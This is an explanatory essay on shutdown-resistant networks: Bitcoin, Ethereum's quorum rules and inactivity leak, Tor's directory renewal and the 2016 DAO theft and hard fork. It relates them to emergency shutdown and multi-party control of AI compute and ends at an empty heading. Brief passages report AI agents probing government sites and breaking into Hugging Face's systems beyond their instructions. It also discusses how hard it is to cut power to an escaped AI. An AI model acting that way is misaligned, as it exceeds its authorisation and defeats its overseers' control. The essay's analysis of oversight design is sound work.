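# Networks built so that nobody can shut them down, how some were overridden, and what this means for AI compute

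## How networks without an owner work, and what it means to stop one

Blockchains, the anonymity network Tor and many file-sharing systems are networks that no single company or government runs. Their designers spread control over many participants so that no one authority could switch them off. Yet participants have several times agreed to set a network's rules aside to stop a blockchain, block somebody's account or rewrite the record of who owned what. An override is any such collective act. Overrides also matter for AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, because whoever can switch those off in an emergency can usually take them over as well.

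### Peer-to-peer networks, blockchains and Tor

A peer-to-peer network is a group of computers that deal with one another directly instead of going through a central server. Similarly, neighbours who copy a recipe from each other can keep spreading it after the library closes, as long as one of them still has it and will share it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) identifies two kinds of centre that such a network lacks: a server through which all synchronisation passes, and an organisation that assigns each machine its work. The member computers, or nodes, start and coordinate tasks themselves. If one fails, the others reorganise and carry on, and new nodes can join without anyone's approval.

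A blockchain is a peer-to-peer network that keeps a ledger, usually of who owns which coins. It works like a savings club with no treasurer, where every member has a full copy of the account book. Members announce their payments, someone proposes a new page, the others check it against their own copies, and if it follows the rules they all add it. Each page is called a block and carries a short digital fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old page has to redo every later one, and the other members will notice.

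Bitcoin's miners decide which page, or block, comes next by racing to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner adds the block. Ethereum, where most early experiments with programmable money took place, worked the same way until 2022 but now relies on validators, who put up a deposit and vote. The number or share of participants who must agree is called the quorum. A block has finality once the rules no longer allow anyone to replace it. This happens when enough validators have signed the block, whereas with miners finality is a matter of degree, because each further block makes it more expensive to replace earlier ones. But finality depends on the software, and the people who run the software can always install a different version.

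When they do, the result is a fork. A hard fork is a rule change that old software rejects, so those who refuse it end up on a separate network. If half a chess club decided that pawns may move backwards, members with the old rule book would see illegal moves and refuse to play on, and the club would split in two. A soft fork tightens the rules, so old software still accepts the outcome. If most members agreed never to castle, every game they played would still be legal under the old rules, and nobody would have to leave.

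Some blockchains also store programs called smart contracts. Each has a fixed address on the ledger and runs as written when users send it transactions. Ethereum's developer guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, uses an analogy from Nick Szabo, who coined the term. He compared a smart contract to a vending machine, which gives a snack to anyone who inserts the right coins and presses the right button, with no shopkeeper present. Nobody can delete a smart contract by default, and nobody can reverse a transaction with it. A contract receives data from outside the blockchain only if someone supplies it through a separate tool called an oracle. Contracts can also require several signatures before they act. If a contract requires four of seven, any four key-holders can release the funds, so losing three keys doesn't lock the funds, and a thief with three keys can't take them.

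Tor, which has no ledger, hides who is talking to whom by sending traffic through a chain of volunteer servers, or relays. This is like sending a letter inside several envelopes through a chain of friends who each know only the next address. According to the Tor Project's *A short introduction to Tor*, every user's software must download an up-to-date signed directory of the relays, issued by a small set of directory authorities. The Tor Project's *Client operation* adds that each directory has a start time and an end time and counts as live only between them. Tor therefore depends on renewal, a periodic signature or software update without which a system stops.

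### Three meanings of "unstoppable"

People who call a network unstoppable may mean that outsiders, such as police, courts or a hostile company, cannot shut it down. They can also mean that a few insiders cannot take it over (known as capture), or that the participants cannot stop it even if they act together. A network can have one of these properties and lack the others.

Early Tor had a fair amount of protection against outside attackers but very little against the authorities that signed its directories. User software accepted the newest signed directory from any authority. If an attacker knocked out one authority, the others still issued directories. But a single dishonest authority could for a time give users a completely distorted picture of the network, according to the Tor Project's *Tor directory protocol, version 3*, and each additional authority made the problem worse. Nothing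 prevented the authorities from agreeing to stop signing, either.

In the reverse case, seven organisations might put their AI chips in one building and lock the controls so that nothing runs unless four of them sign. As long as the lock holds, no single owner can take over the machines, but an outsider can cut the power, and the owners can agree to turn everything off. Kryś and colleagues include several parties sharing one location in their list of possible ways to organise AI training, but they mark it as hypothetical and give no example.

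It is harder to find a network that is immune only to its participants' joint decision to stop it, because anyone who has captured a network can normally switch it off too. A smart contract with no owner and no stop command comes close. Even if all its users agree that it should stop, it will still run for anyone who sends it a transaction. The people who operate Ethereum are outsiders to the contract and can override it, as they did in 2016 with an investment fund called The DAO.

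The participants in any network of machines could shut it down by all unplugging their machines on the same day. But in an open peer-to-peer network, a majority that decides to stop cannot stop the machines of those who disagree. The network shrinks when the majority leaves, and the rest keep running it. An attractive design for AI compute would protect it against capture and also give its custodians, the parties that each hold one share of the control, a working way to stop it jointly.

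### Halts, freezes and reversals

An override can be a halt, a freeze or a reversal. A halt stops the whole network from processing anything, like a bank that locks its doors and turns off its cash machines. A freeze blocks particular accounts while the rest of the network keeps running. A reversal changes recorded balances or discards recorded history (a rollback). Ethereum's 2016 hard fork was only a reversal. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) describes an "irregular state change" that moved the coins of a list of accounts into one contract without changing the protocol.

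These acts also require different kinds of rule change. Refusing to process a thief's payments only tightens the rules, so validators can do it with a soft fork. Forcibly moving the thief's balance breaks the old rules, so it normally takes a hard fork, which risks splitting the network.

Reversing entries in a ledger is very different from halting a machine. Participants can repair a ledger by agreeing on new entries, but this doesn't undo what has happened outside it. A thief who has already swapped the coins for cash keeps the cash. Almost everything an AI system does happens outside a ledger. In one incident reported in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), AI agents found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had told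 them to do. Editing a log would not have stopped those agents, and the post would have stayed up even if someone had stopped them.

Successful reversals are weak evidence that a group could stop a data centre in time. They do show that large numbers of strangers can agree on an exceptional act, and that finding applies to AI compute too. A freeze has a closer counterpart in AI than a reversal does, which is cutting off one model or customer while other workloads continue.

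### Why the question arises for AI compute

AI compute is concentrated in a few buildings and belongs to a few owners. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, with an estimated 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nobody can hide buildings of this size, and a handful of people control the doors, the cables and the power supply. An owner can therefore stop the machines easily, and a host state can pressure the owner to do so. The same people can just as easily seize the machines or keep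 them running for their own purposes. If the owner refuses to stop them, a state has a harder task. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, and the realistic way to compel an unwilling firm is through the courts. Many of these obstacles are legal, however, and would not stop someone willing to seize the machines unlawfully.

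For now, AI companies decide for themselves when to pause, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July, agents built on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The post also describes a smaller, more routine kind of pause. When monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

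In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again and, according to the Los Angeles Times, promised to resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI chose when to stop, how much to stop and when to resume, so the pause is good evidence that a willing operator can halt frontier training but no evidence about whether an unwilling one could be stopped.

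The company that trains a model may also not own the chips. Most AI compute belongs to the big cloud companies, and Epoch AI says only that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own. A cloud company could presumably cut off a developer that rents its chips. This adds one more party that could stop a model, but it doesn't give the public or a rival any say.

Two American proposals would let government officials order AI shutdowns. A panel of experts convened by California's governor recommended in November 2026 that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with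 penalties of up to $20 million a day for defiance. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November. Each proposal would give this power to a single government, leaving open what happens if that government is itself the danger.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the evidence on whether several parties could jointly control such a switch comes from related fields, and some of it applies more widely than the rest.

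The firmest results are the mathematical ones about voting. They establish how many participants it takes to force, block or fake a decision, given a limit on how many are faulty or dishonest. They can't establish whether seven custodians are in fact separate or are two companies using seven names.

Studying a single override closely, such as Ethereum's in 2016, shows who proposed the change, how long it took, who refused and what became of them, but not how often such attempts succeed. A longer series of cases helps with that, but it is skewed because a halted blockchain makes the news, while most proposals abandoned in a developers' chat do not. Including refusals and overrides that failed to hold partly corrects this skew, and these cases deserve more weight than their small number would suggest.

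Researchers can also count how many miners, validators or owners it would take to control a network. These counts tend to make control look more widely spread than it is, because several names may share one owner. They also measure only the ability to take over a network, so they should be considered alongside actual takeovers.

Tor and other systems that stop by default unless their signers renew them have run for years, but a long record of punctual renewals reveals little about what the signers would do if they had good reason to withhold one. Police raids, court orders and government blocks test only resistance to outsiders. Designs for AI chips that several parties must unlock together show what engineers believe they can build, but not how the custodians would respond to an ambiguous alarm while a rival's model was running on the machines.

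## What theory says about who can stop a network

When computers decide by vote, we can calculate how many it takes to force a decision and how many to block one. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a voting scheme that keeps several copies of a computer service in step even when some copies crash or are taken over by an attacker. A fault is "Byzantine" if the faulty machine may do anything, including going silent, sending nonsense, or telling one machine yes and another no. In the paper's test, a file server using the scheme ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one. Many blockchains now use voting schemes derived from this one.

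### Why a third of the voters can block a decision

Suppose n validators vote on each block and up to f of them may be faulty. When a vote doesn't arrive, the others can't tell whether the validator is refusing to answer or its connection is slow. They can't wait for all n votes, because f may never come, so they must be able to decide with n − f. But the missing f validators may all be honest and slow. In that case, all the faulty validators are among those that voted, and only n − 2f of the votes are honest. For the honest votes to outnumber the faulty ones, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f. The smallest group that can tolerate f faulty validators therefore has 3f + 1 members.

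Such a group needs 2f + 1 votes to make a decision. With 100 equal validators, f is 33 and a block needs 67 votes, just over two thirds. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members, because 67 + 67 is 34 more than 100. If at most 33 validators are faulty, at least one of those 34 is honest and won't vote for two conflicting blocks, so the network can't approve both.

The high quorum also lets 34 validators veto every block by staying silent, without forging anything or breaking into anyone's machine. Only 66 votes then remain, which is too few to pass a block. A blockchain that follows the scheme strictly adds no more blocks until some of the 34 return, and blockchains of this kind, such as the Cosmos Hub, have stopped completely.

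The 34 can do more harm than a strike if they are willing to cheat by voting for two conflicting blocks at once. If they also manage to steer 33 of the honest validators towards each block, both blocks reach 67. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a page on Ethereum's official site, describes this as possible in theory but extremely expensive, because the double votes are signed evidence and the attackers would lose their whole deposit. A strike leaves no such evidence, since from the outside it looks just like a power cut.

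### Bitcoin carries on with whoever is left

Bitcoin has no quorum. A miner who solves the puzzle adds a block without waiting for anyone's vote, so the remaining miners can continue without those who leave. Blocks come more slowly with less computing power, until the puzzle gets easier. According to the Bitcoin developer guide's *Block Chain*, the software checks every 2,016 blocks how long those blocks took, compares that with a target of two weeks, or ten minutes a block, and changes the difficulty in proportion, within limits.

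If half the mining power leaves right after a difficulty adjustment, blocks take 20 minutes on average, and the next adjustment comes after 2,016 blocks, or four weeks, the longest wait in this case. The difficulty then halves, and blocks take ten minutes again. If the same miners leave halfway through a period, the adjustment comes sooner. The period lasts three weeks, one at the old pace and two at the new, so the difficulty falls by only a third, and blocks take a little over 13 minutes until the following adjustment.

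If nine tenths of Bitcoin's mining power left, a block would take 100 minutes, and the next difficulty adjustment could be 20 weeks away. Bitcoin has no emergency rule for this. Its testnets, which developers use for practice, have one, but the same rule on the real network would give miners a reason to lie about when they made their blocks, according to Bitcoin Optech's *Difficulty adjustment algorithms*.

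Bitcoin has been through several sudden losses of mining power. *bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026) attributes a visible dip in mid-2021 to China's crackdown on miners. The network kept going, though the difficulty took 253 days to regain its earlier peak (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak*, 2026). In late January 2026, storms in North America briefly cut miners' output to about 700 quintillion guesses a second, from a usual 900 to 1,200 quintillion (CryptoPotato, *Bitcoin Records Second-Largest Difficulty Drop of 2026*, 2026). In November 2026, a calmer month, the difficulty still fell 9.13% on the 14th (NewsBTC, *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room*, 2026) and rose 7.61% on the 27th (BTC Mining Markets, *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760*, 2026).

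To stop Bitcoin, miners would have to keep mining. A group with more than half of the mining power could publish empty blocks and ignore everyone else's. The software follows the chain with the most work behind it, so no payment would go through. But the group would have to keep paying for electricity for as long as it wanted the stop to last. It would also need a majority of the mining power, whereas 34 silent validators are enough to stop a voting network.

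### How Ethereum wears down a strike

Ethereum weights each validator's vote by its deposit, or stake, and finality requires votes from two thirds of the total stake. Ethereum's designers didn't want a third of the stake to be able to block finality forever, so they added a penalty called the inactivity leak. If more than four epochs (25.6 minutes) pass without finality, validators who aren't voting start to lose their deposits, very slowly at first and then faster and faster.

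Suppose validators with 40% of the stake go offline. Of every 100 coins staked, 60 are still voting, which is less than the two thirds needed for finality. The leak shrinks the absent validators' 40 coins by a quarter, to 30. The 60 voting coins are then two thirds of the remaining 90, and finality returns without anyone having to persuade the absent validators to come back or agree to remove them.

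According to *Part 2* of the technical handbook eth2book.info, an offline validator with balance B loses t × B/α in the t-th epoch without finality, where α is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If the balance in this formula shrank continuously, a fraction e^(−t²/2α) of the original would remain after t epochs. If the formula always used the original balance, the validator would lose about t²/2α of it in total. The real rule lowers the balance in steps, and its result lies between these two. Losing a quarter therefore takes roughly 2,900 to 3,100 epochs, or about 13 to 14 days. A strike by 34% of the stake would end in less than five days, because that stake would have to lose only about 3% of its value, whereas a strike by half the stake would last almost three weeks.

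Because the loss grows with the square of the time, a striker loses only about 0.15% of the deposit through the leak in a day, but about 7% in a week. The network's participants could spend the first day or two arguing over whether something had gone badly wrong without ruining anybody, but a minority can't hold out for months.

During the leak, each missed vote adds four to a validator's inactivity score and each correct vote subtracts one, so a validator that is online at least 80% of the time loses almost nothing. Validators that keep voting earn no rewards while the leak lasts, because otherwise an attacker could profit from knocking competitors offline. The leak also continues for a while after voters reach two thirds. Before Ethereum's launch, test networks that stopped it at exactly that point repeatedly gained and lost finality as a few validators came and went.

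Estimates of recovery time are less certain for very large outages. The handbook gives almost three weeks as a rough upper bound, however many validators disappear, because by then the rules eject anyone who has lost about half of a standard deposit. But Sigma Prime's *Inactivity leak under MaxEB (EIP-7251)*, an analysis by one of the teams that write Ethereum's software, notes that ejected validators have to queue, and that the queue would take months to clear if more than a third of them had to leave. So recovery would depend almost entirely on the missing validators' balances shrinking. If 60% of the stake vanished, those balances would have to shrink by two thirds before the network recovered, which takes between three and four weeks by the handbook's formula.

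Ethereum also keeps producing blocks and processing payments while it lacks finality, so a strike by a third of the stake wouldn't fully halt it. The leak first began on the main network on 12 May 2023, when finality was delayed for nine epochs in a row, about an hour. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* describes the delay as a problem that alarmed developers but that users largely didn't notice.

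The leak could split Ethereum into two networks. If a cut cable divided the validators into two groups, each group would treat the other as absent and gradually reduce the other's deposits on its own copy of the ledger. After some weeks, both groups would reach finality separately. The designers accepted this outcome for any fault that people can't repair within a few weeks.

Attackers can also exploit penalties for silence. Castro and Liskov criticised earlier voting systems that expelled slow members, because an attacker could delay honest machines until the others expelled them, and delaying a machine is usually easier than taking it over. Princeton researchers Doumanidis and Apostolaki describe a similar danger for Ethereum, where someone could exploit weaknesses in internet routing to set off the leak from outside and cost all the validators money.

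If participants halt such a network by abstaining, the halt ends on its own. This is desirable if the absentees had a power outage or were holding out for a bribe. But if they stopped because they saw a real danger, the leak would give control of the network to the people who ignored the danger.

### How many can run a system and how many can stop it

The same trade-off appears in any system that needs signatures to continue. If a system runs only while k of its n parties sign, any k parties can keep it running against the wishes of the rest. Any n − k + 1 parties can stop it by refusing to sign, because fewer than k are then left. Each extra signature needed to run the system therefore reduces by one the number of refusals needed to stop it.

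The table shows this for ten parties. Its last column assumes that each party is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed to run | Refusals that stop it | Time lost to accidental stops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 5 | less than 0.01% |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | about 0.1% |
| 9 of 10 | 2 | about 9% |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | about 40% |

Requiring seven of ten signatures follows the same two-thirds rule, with f equal to 3. Requiring all ten would make capture much harder, since an attacker would have to control or coerce every signer, but one dead battery or lost key would then stop the system, and it would be idle two days in every five. If five or fewer signatures were enough, two separate groups of five could each run the system and give it contradictory orders.

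A high k also makes it easier for parties to demand payment for their signatures. When everybody's signature is required, any one party can refuse until the others pay, like the last homeowner on a street that a developer wants to buy. At seven of ten, four parties would have to hold out together, and each would be tempted to settle early. How much they could demand depends on how much a stop costs the others. The owners of an expensive data centre would lose a lot while its chips sat idle, so they might push for a lower k and give up some of their protection against capture.

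How soon a refusal takes effect depends on how often the parties must sign. If they sign once a year, a refusal in February may change nothing until December. If they sign very often, a refusal takes effect almost immediately, but a short network fault can also cause a stop.

Some systems have the opposite default and run until k of n parties sign an order to stop. Accidents rarely interrupt such a system, but n − k + 1 parties can keep it running by not signing, and so can an attacker who cuts the signers' communications. If signatures are required to continue instead, the system stops when too few parties sign. Stopping by mistake is safer than running by mistake if the system is dangerous, but it does more harm if people depend on the system.

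### Networks that survive damage

This arithmetic only helps if the votes can get through. Baran's *On Distributed Communications* (1964), written for the US Air Force, studied how several hundred communication stations could keep communicating after an enemy attack. In a centralised network, every station connects through one hub, so destroying the hub cuts off every station. A decentralised network joins several such stars together, so it doesn't always depend on one point, but losing a few hubs can still break it. Baran preferred a distributed network, a mesh in which each station connects to several neighbours and no station is in charge.

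He simulated attacks on a grid of 18 by 18 stations and counted a station as surviving only if it still worked and was connected to the largest remaining group. With about three times the minimum number of links, the network lost very few stations beyond those the attack destroyed, and adding many more links hardly helped. The network withstood increasingly heavy attacks up to a certain level, but deteriorated quickly past it.

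Much of the mesh's strength came from choosing routes after the damage was done. When Baran gave each pair of stations three separate routes fixed in advance, the network did much worse, because an attack could break all three while other usable paths remained.

All stations are alike in Baran's grid, but many real networks grew around a few very well-connected members, or hubs. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared computer models of both kinds, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the network with hubs, removing 5% of the nodes at random did not change the average number of steps between two nodes, because a random pick nearly always hits a minor node. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled that number. The network with hubs broke into small fragments after losing about 18% of its nodes, starting with the largest hubs,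 while the evenly connected one broke up at about 28%.

They found the same pattern in a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average distance between those left, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and at about 3% the network broke up. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, a follow-up that uses a different measure of how well traffic flows, reports the same contrast. The map is more than 25 years old, so its exact figures are a poor guide to today's internet, but the general result applies wherever a few hubs carry most of the connections.

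A network can therefore have an excellent record of surviving accidents and still be easy to stop for anyone who knows where its hubs are. These studies also measure only connections, not ownership. If one owner holds all 324 stations in a perfect mesh, that owner can order them all off. Five companies own most AI compute, so its ownership is concentrated however the machines are connected.

### Independent parties and dissenters who go on alone

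The calculations on voting and redundancy assume that the parties fail independently. Castro and Liskov state this assumption and recommend that each machine run different software and have a different administrator and master password. Baran (1962) explains in *On Distributed Communications Networks* that when disturbances hit each added element more or less separately, a steady increase in the number of elements can bring an exponential gain in reliability. If the disturbances hit all the elements together, the gain disappears. For example, if the ten parties in the table all rent their servers from one company that is down 5% of the time, the system is also down 5% of the time, even if it needs only one signature.

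Independence is hard to get even for people who want it. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a review of Castro and Liskov's work of the same name, points out that separate teams writing separate versions of a program tend to make similar mistakes in the same difficult parts. Ethereum's outage in May 2023 began in two programs that validators use to take part in the voting, both of which wasted computing power on nearly worthless messages. Participation fell to 30.7% in the worst epoch. One of the programs, Prysm, ran on 37.6% of validating nodes, according to Blockworks, so a fault in that program alone could stop more than a third of the nodes from voting, no matter how many people owned them.

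Deliberate action raises the same problem. Suppose a system requires seven of ten signatures, and one company secretly controls four of them. That company can stop the system alone and needs only three more signatures to run it. The formula still holds, but n overstates the number of independent signers.

A veto also works only if the people it blocks can't carry on without those who cast it. When 34 of 100 validators go on strike, the remaining 66 can make a hard fork by installing software that removes the strikers from the list of voters, which gives the 66 all the votes. The strikers can make their own fork, and users and exchanges then decide which network they want. Ethereum's own account of possible attacks describes a fork as the last defence against a captured majority. Honest validators would move to a version without the attacker, whose enormous deposit would lose most of its value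 because hardly anyone would accept coins from the abandoned network. The move would be painful, according to the same page, because some users would lose money and others who had profited from the attack might resist.

Participants in a blockchain have a reason not to go on alone, because a coin is worth little if nobody else accepts it. Owners of AI compute don't have this reason. If they take their chips out of a joint arrangement, they can still run a model on them, and the model is just as useful without their former partners' approval. A rule requiring k signatures from AI custodians would therefore have to be built into the machines, so that the chips can't run without those signatures.

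## The 2016 Ethereum fork after the DAO theft

Ethereum's users split into two networks in July 2016, when most of them agreed to take back coins stolen from an investment fund called The DAO. They had about a month to act, and their first remedy failed.

### A fund without managers

The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation) was a venture capital fund that ran as a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's coin, and received tokens. According to IEEE Spectrum, the tokens gave them a proportional share of the fund and a vote on its investments. A company called Slock.it developed the fund, and a few prominent Ethereum figures agreed to serve as its "curators". It raised the equivalent of $150 million in 28 days, according to *Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018). Ether's price was rising fast at the time, from about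 $0.90 in December 2015 to nearly $15 by the following May, according to *Distributed Governance*.

Investors who wanted to withdraw their money first had to split off into a "child DAO", a new fund running the same code, and leave the money there for 27 days.

The flaw was in the code for splitting. The computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, compares it to a cash machine that checks your balance and hands over the money before deducting it. This order was dangerous because a payment to a smart contract on Ethereum can trigger that contract's own code, which can make another request before the deduction. The thief's contract requested a split from The DAO and, when the ether arrived, immediately requested another. The DAO's records still showed the full balance, so it paid again.

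In May, before the theft, Sirer and two colleagues publicly called for a moratorium on The DAO. On 14 June, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) said that developers had found a flaw of this type and reportedly fixed it. Three days later, the thief used the flaw against the live fund.

### The theft and the 27-day lock

On 17 June the thief moved about 3.6 million ether, worth some $55 million, or about 30% of the fund, into a child DAO. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, announced the attack the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). He pointed out that under the fund's own rules, the thief couldn't move the ether out of the child DAO for about 27 days.

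SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that, in the meantime, people were spamming the network to slow the thief down. Cryptocurrency exchanges blocked ways to cash out, according to DuPont (2017), a researcher who studied the fund's governance. In his post, Buterin told exchanges they could safely resume trading ether and asked miners to resume accepting transactions as normal. A group of friendly hackers later used the same flaw to drain the rest of the fund into their own child DAO to keep it from the thief.

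The fund's designers had added the delay to make it hard for investors to take money out, not to guard against theft. But it made every later step possible, and some people noticed this at once. Peter Van Valkenburgh of the research group Coin Center told Bitcoin Magazine (2016) that the delay would give users, miners and developers time to decide what to do, including whether to accept the loss.

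The lock expired on 14 July, six days before the remedy took effect. The thief couldn't withdraw the ether during those six days, because the end of the lock only allowed the withdrawal process to begin. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) gives 34 days for turning a child DAO back into ether, and at least seven for upgrading its code. So the community had more than 27 days, though nobody could be sure how many more.

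### The freeze that miners abandoned

In his post on the first day, Buterin proposed a soft fork in which miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. He stressed that there would be "NO ROLLBACK", so the freeze would only buy time.

On 24 June the developers released the software for the freeze as version 1.4.8, named "DAO Wars", of Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum. They left the decision to the miners. Every step that a smart contract takes uses gas, a unit of computation that the sender pays for, and each block has a gas limit that miners can raise or lower slightly. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, explained how miners would vote through this limit. Those in favour of the freeze would start Geth with a special option that pulled the limit down from 4.7 million towards 3.14 million, and opponents would do nothing. If the limit was 4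 million or less at block 1,800,000, about six days later, all the updated software would enforce the freeze, even on machines whose owners had voted against it.

The freeze would have locked every child DAO, including those of investors who had split off honestly. The developers promised a later patch to release them. Even with the freeze, the friendly hackers could have returned only about 0.70 ether for each ether invested, and the rest would have stayed locked in the thief's child DAO.

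On 28 June, two days before the deadline, a post on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016) explained that the freeze would open Ethereum to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a system with useless work. An attacker could send miners a program that performed a million pointless calculations and then tried to move money out of The DAO. A miner would have to run the whole program to discover the forbidden last step. The sender normally pays for the computation even if a program fails, but under the freeze the miner had to discard the entire transaction, including the fee. The attacker could therefore offer an enormous fee to get to the front of the queue without ever having to pay it. Miners would then waste time on these programs and produce mostly empty blocks.

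The miners could not screen the programs in advance either. A program can disguise the address it will call, or turn harmful only after a certain block number. No method can predict what every possible program will do without running it. The post suggested lowering the gas limit or banning the offending senders, but described both as partial fixes.

Felix Lange confirmed the problem the same day in *Security Alert* (2016), a post on Ethereum's official blog. Lange rated an attack highly likely and advised the community to vote against the freeze until someone found a better solution. According to the DAO Wiki, miners moved the gas limit back above 4 million almost immediately, and 30 June passed without a freeze.

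A week later, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the same attack would work whenever a majority of miners tried to exclude transactions based on what those transactions do when run. This limits freezes, but less than the title suggests. A miner can see who signed a transaction without running it, so refusing all payments from one person's account takes little computation. The ether in The DAO was harder to freeze because it belonged to a program that anyone could call, directly or through another program.

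### The hard fork of 20 July

That left a hard fork or no action. A hard fork would avoid the flooding problem because it would act at a single block, and miners wouldn't have to inspect anything afterwards. Jeffrey Wilcke published the plan on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork* (2016). The developers had already listed the accounts involved, including The DAO and its child DAOs. At the start of block 1,920,000, the software would move all the ether in those accounts into a refund contract.

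Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the project, nor any other single body could make this decision. Geth would support both networks, but the developers had to choose a default for users who expressed no preference. They left this choice to a coin vote on the website Carbonvote. Holders voted by sending a zero-ether transaction to a "yes" or "no" address, and each vote was weighted by the holder's balance. The votes were counted at block 1,894,000, which was a little over four days before the fork, since Ethereum was producing about 6,000 blocks a day. Reijers and colleagues say the count came within 12 hours of the vote's opening.

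Holders of about 3.96 million ether voted for the fork and holders of 0.57 million voted against it, a majority of 87%. Turnout was very low. Buterin later put it at 4.5%, according to Finance Magnates' *Vitalik Buterin*, and Reijers and colleagues give 5%. Sirer's figures suggest a similar turnout. Sirer writes that the thief held 5% of all ether and that another 10% was at risk. If the 12 million ether that the fork moved were 15% of the total, there were about 80 million ether, and the 4.53 million ether counted in the vote were between 5% and 6% of the total. Supporters of the fork held only a third as much ether as it was going to move.

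In the comments under AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), the investor William Mougayar wished that such votes required a two-thirds majority. This vote would have easily met that threshold. But requiring a supermajority doesn't fix low turnout or prevent bribery. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that such votes can always be bought if people are free to create their own keys.

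The result made the fork Geth's default. Anyone who installed the new version would join the forked network unless they started the program with the option "--oppose-dao-fork". Three weeks earlier, updating without choosing an option had counted as a vote against the freeze. Miners who didn't update stayed with the old rules both times. The default therefore had the most effect on people who kept their software up to date without following the argument, and there are no figures on how many did so.

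The fork took effect on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether into the refund contract without the signature of the thief or anyone else who controlled the accounts. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners were mining on the new network and that investors had already received about 4.5 million ether. Investors had to claim their refunds themselves. According to the formal record by Detrio, the refund contract exchanged DAO tokens for ether at the original price of 100 tokens to one ether. The first ten blocks after the change had to carry the label "dao-hard-fork".

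The fork changed only balances and discarded no blocks, though press and academic accounts often call it a rollback. Ethereum's history still includes the theft and all the unrelated payments that people made in the 33 days after it.

The 85% figure is also weaker evidence of miners' opinions than it seems, because miners who expected the fork to win had a good reason to join it whatever they thought of it. Many miners belong to pools, which combine their computing power and share the earnings, and some pools held their own votes. At Ethpool, 65% of the computing power that voted was against supporting the fork, while at its sister pool Ethermine, 75% was in favour. Ethpool supported the fork anyway, because the other large pools were going to, and its members would have lost income on a network that nobody else wanted. The 65% is itself doubtful, since one miner wrote that he had rented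 out his machines, at about 50% above normal mining income, to somebody who wanted to swing the vote.

### The people who stayed behind

Some miners and users carried on with the old ledger, where the thief still had the coins, and their network became Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both networks and could use one without giving up the other. But a payment signed on one network could also be valid on the other. Buterin warned that outsiders could copy such payments across, and told people who wanted to use the old network to take precautions.

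In early September, *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* (Morris, 2016) put the total value of Ethereum Classic at $119 million, which made it the sixth-largest cryptocurrency. This was about a tenth of what all ether had been worth during The DAO's sale. The thief still held about 5% of the old network's coins, worth around $7 million, and had just become able to sell some of them. The fork had therefore removed almost nine tenths of the value of the theft, but it could not remove the rest because the dissenters gave the thief's coins a market.

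Sirer wrote in April 2026 that Ethereum Classic "still limps along", with a market value far below 1% of Ethereum's. His dismissive tone is unsurprising, since he helped write the moratorium call and celebrated the fork with champagne alongside Buterin. The old network's survival for ten years shows that the majority could leave the dissenters but couldn't shut down their network. Its small size shows how much most of the dissenters gave up by staying. Custodians of AI compute who left a joint arrangement might not face such a loss.

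### Was the code the law?

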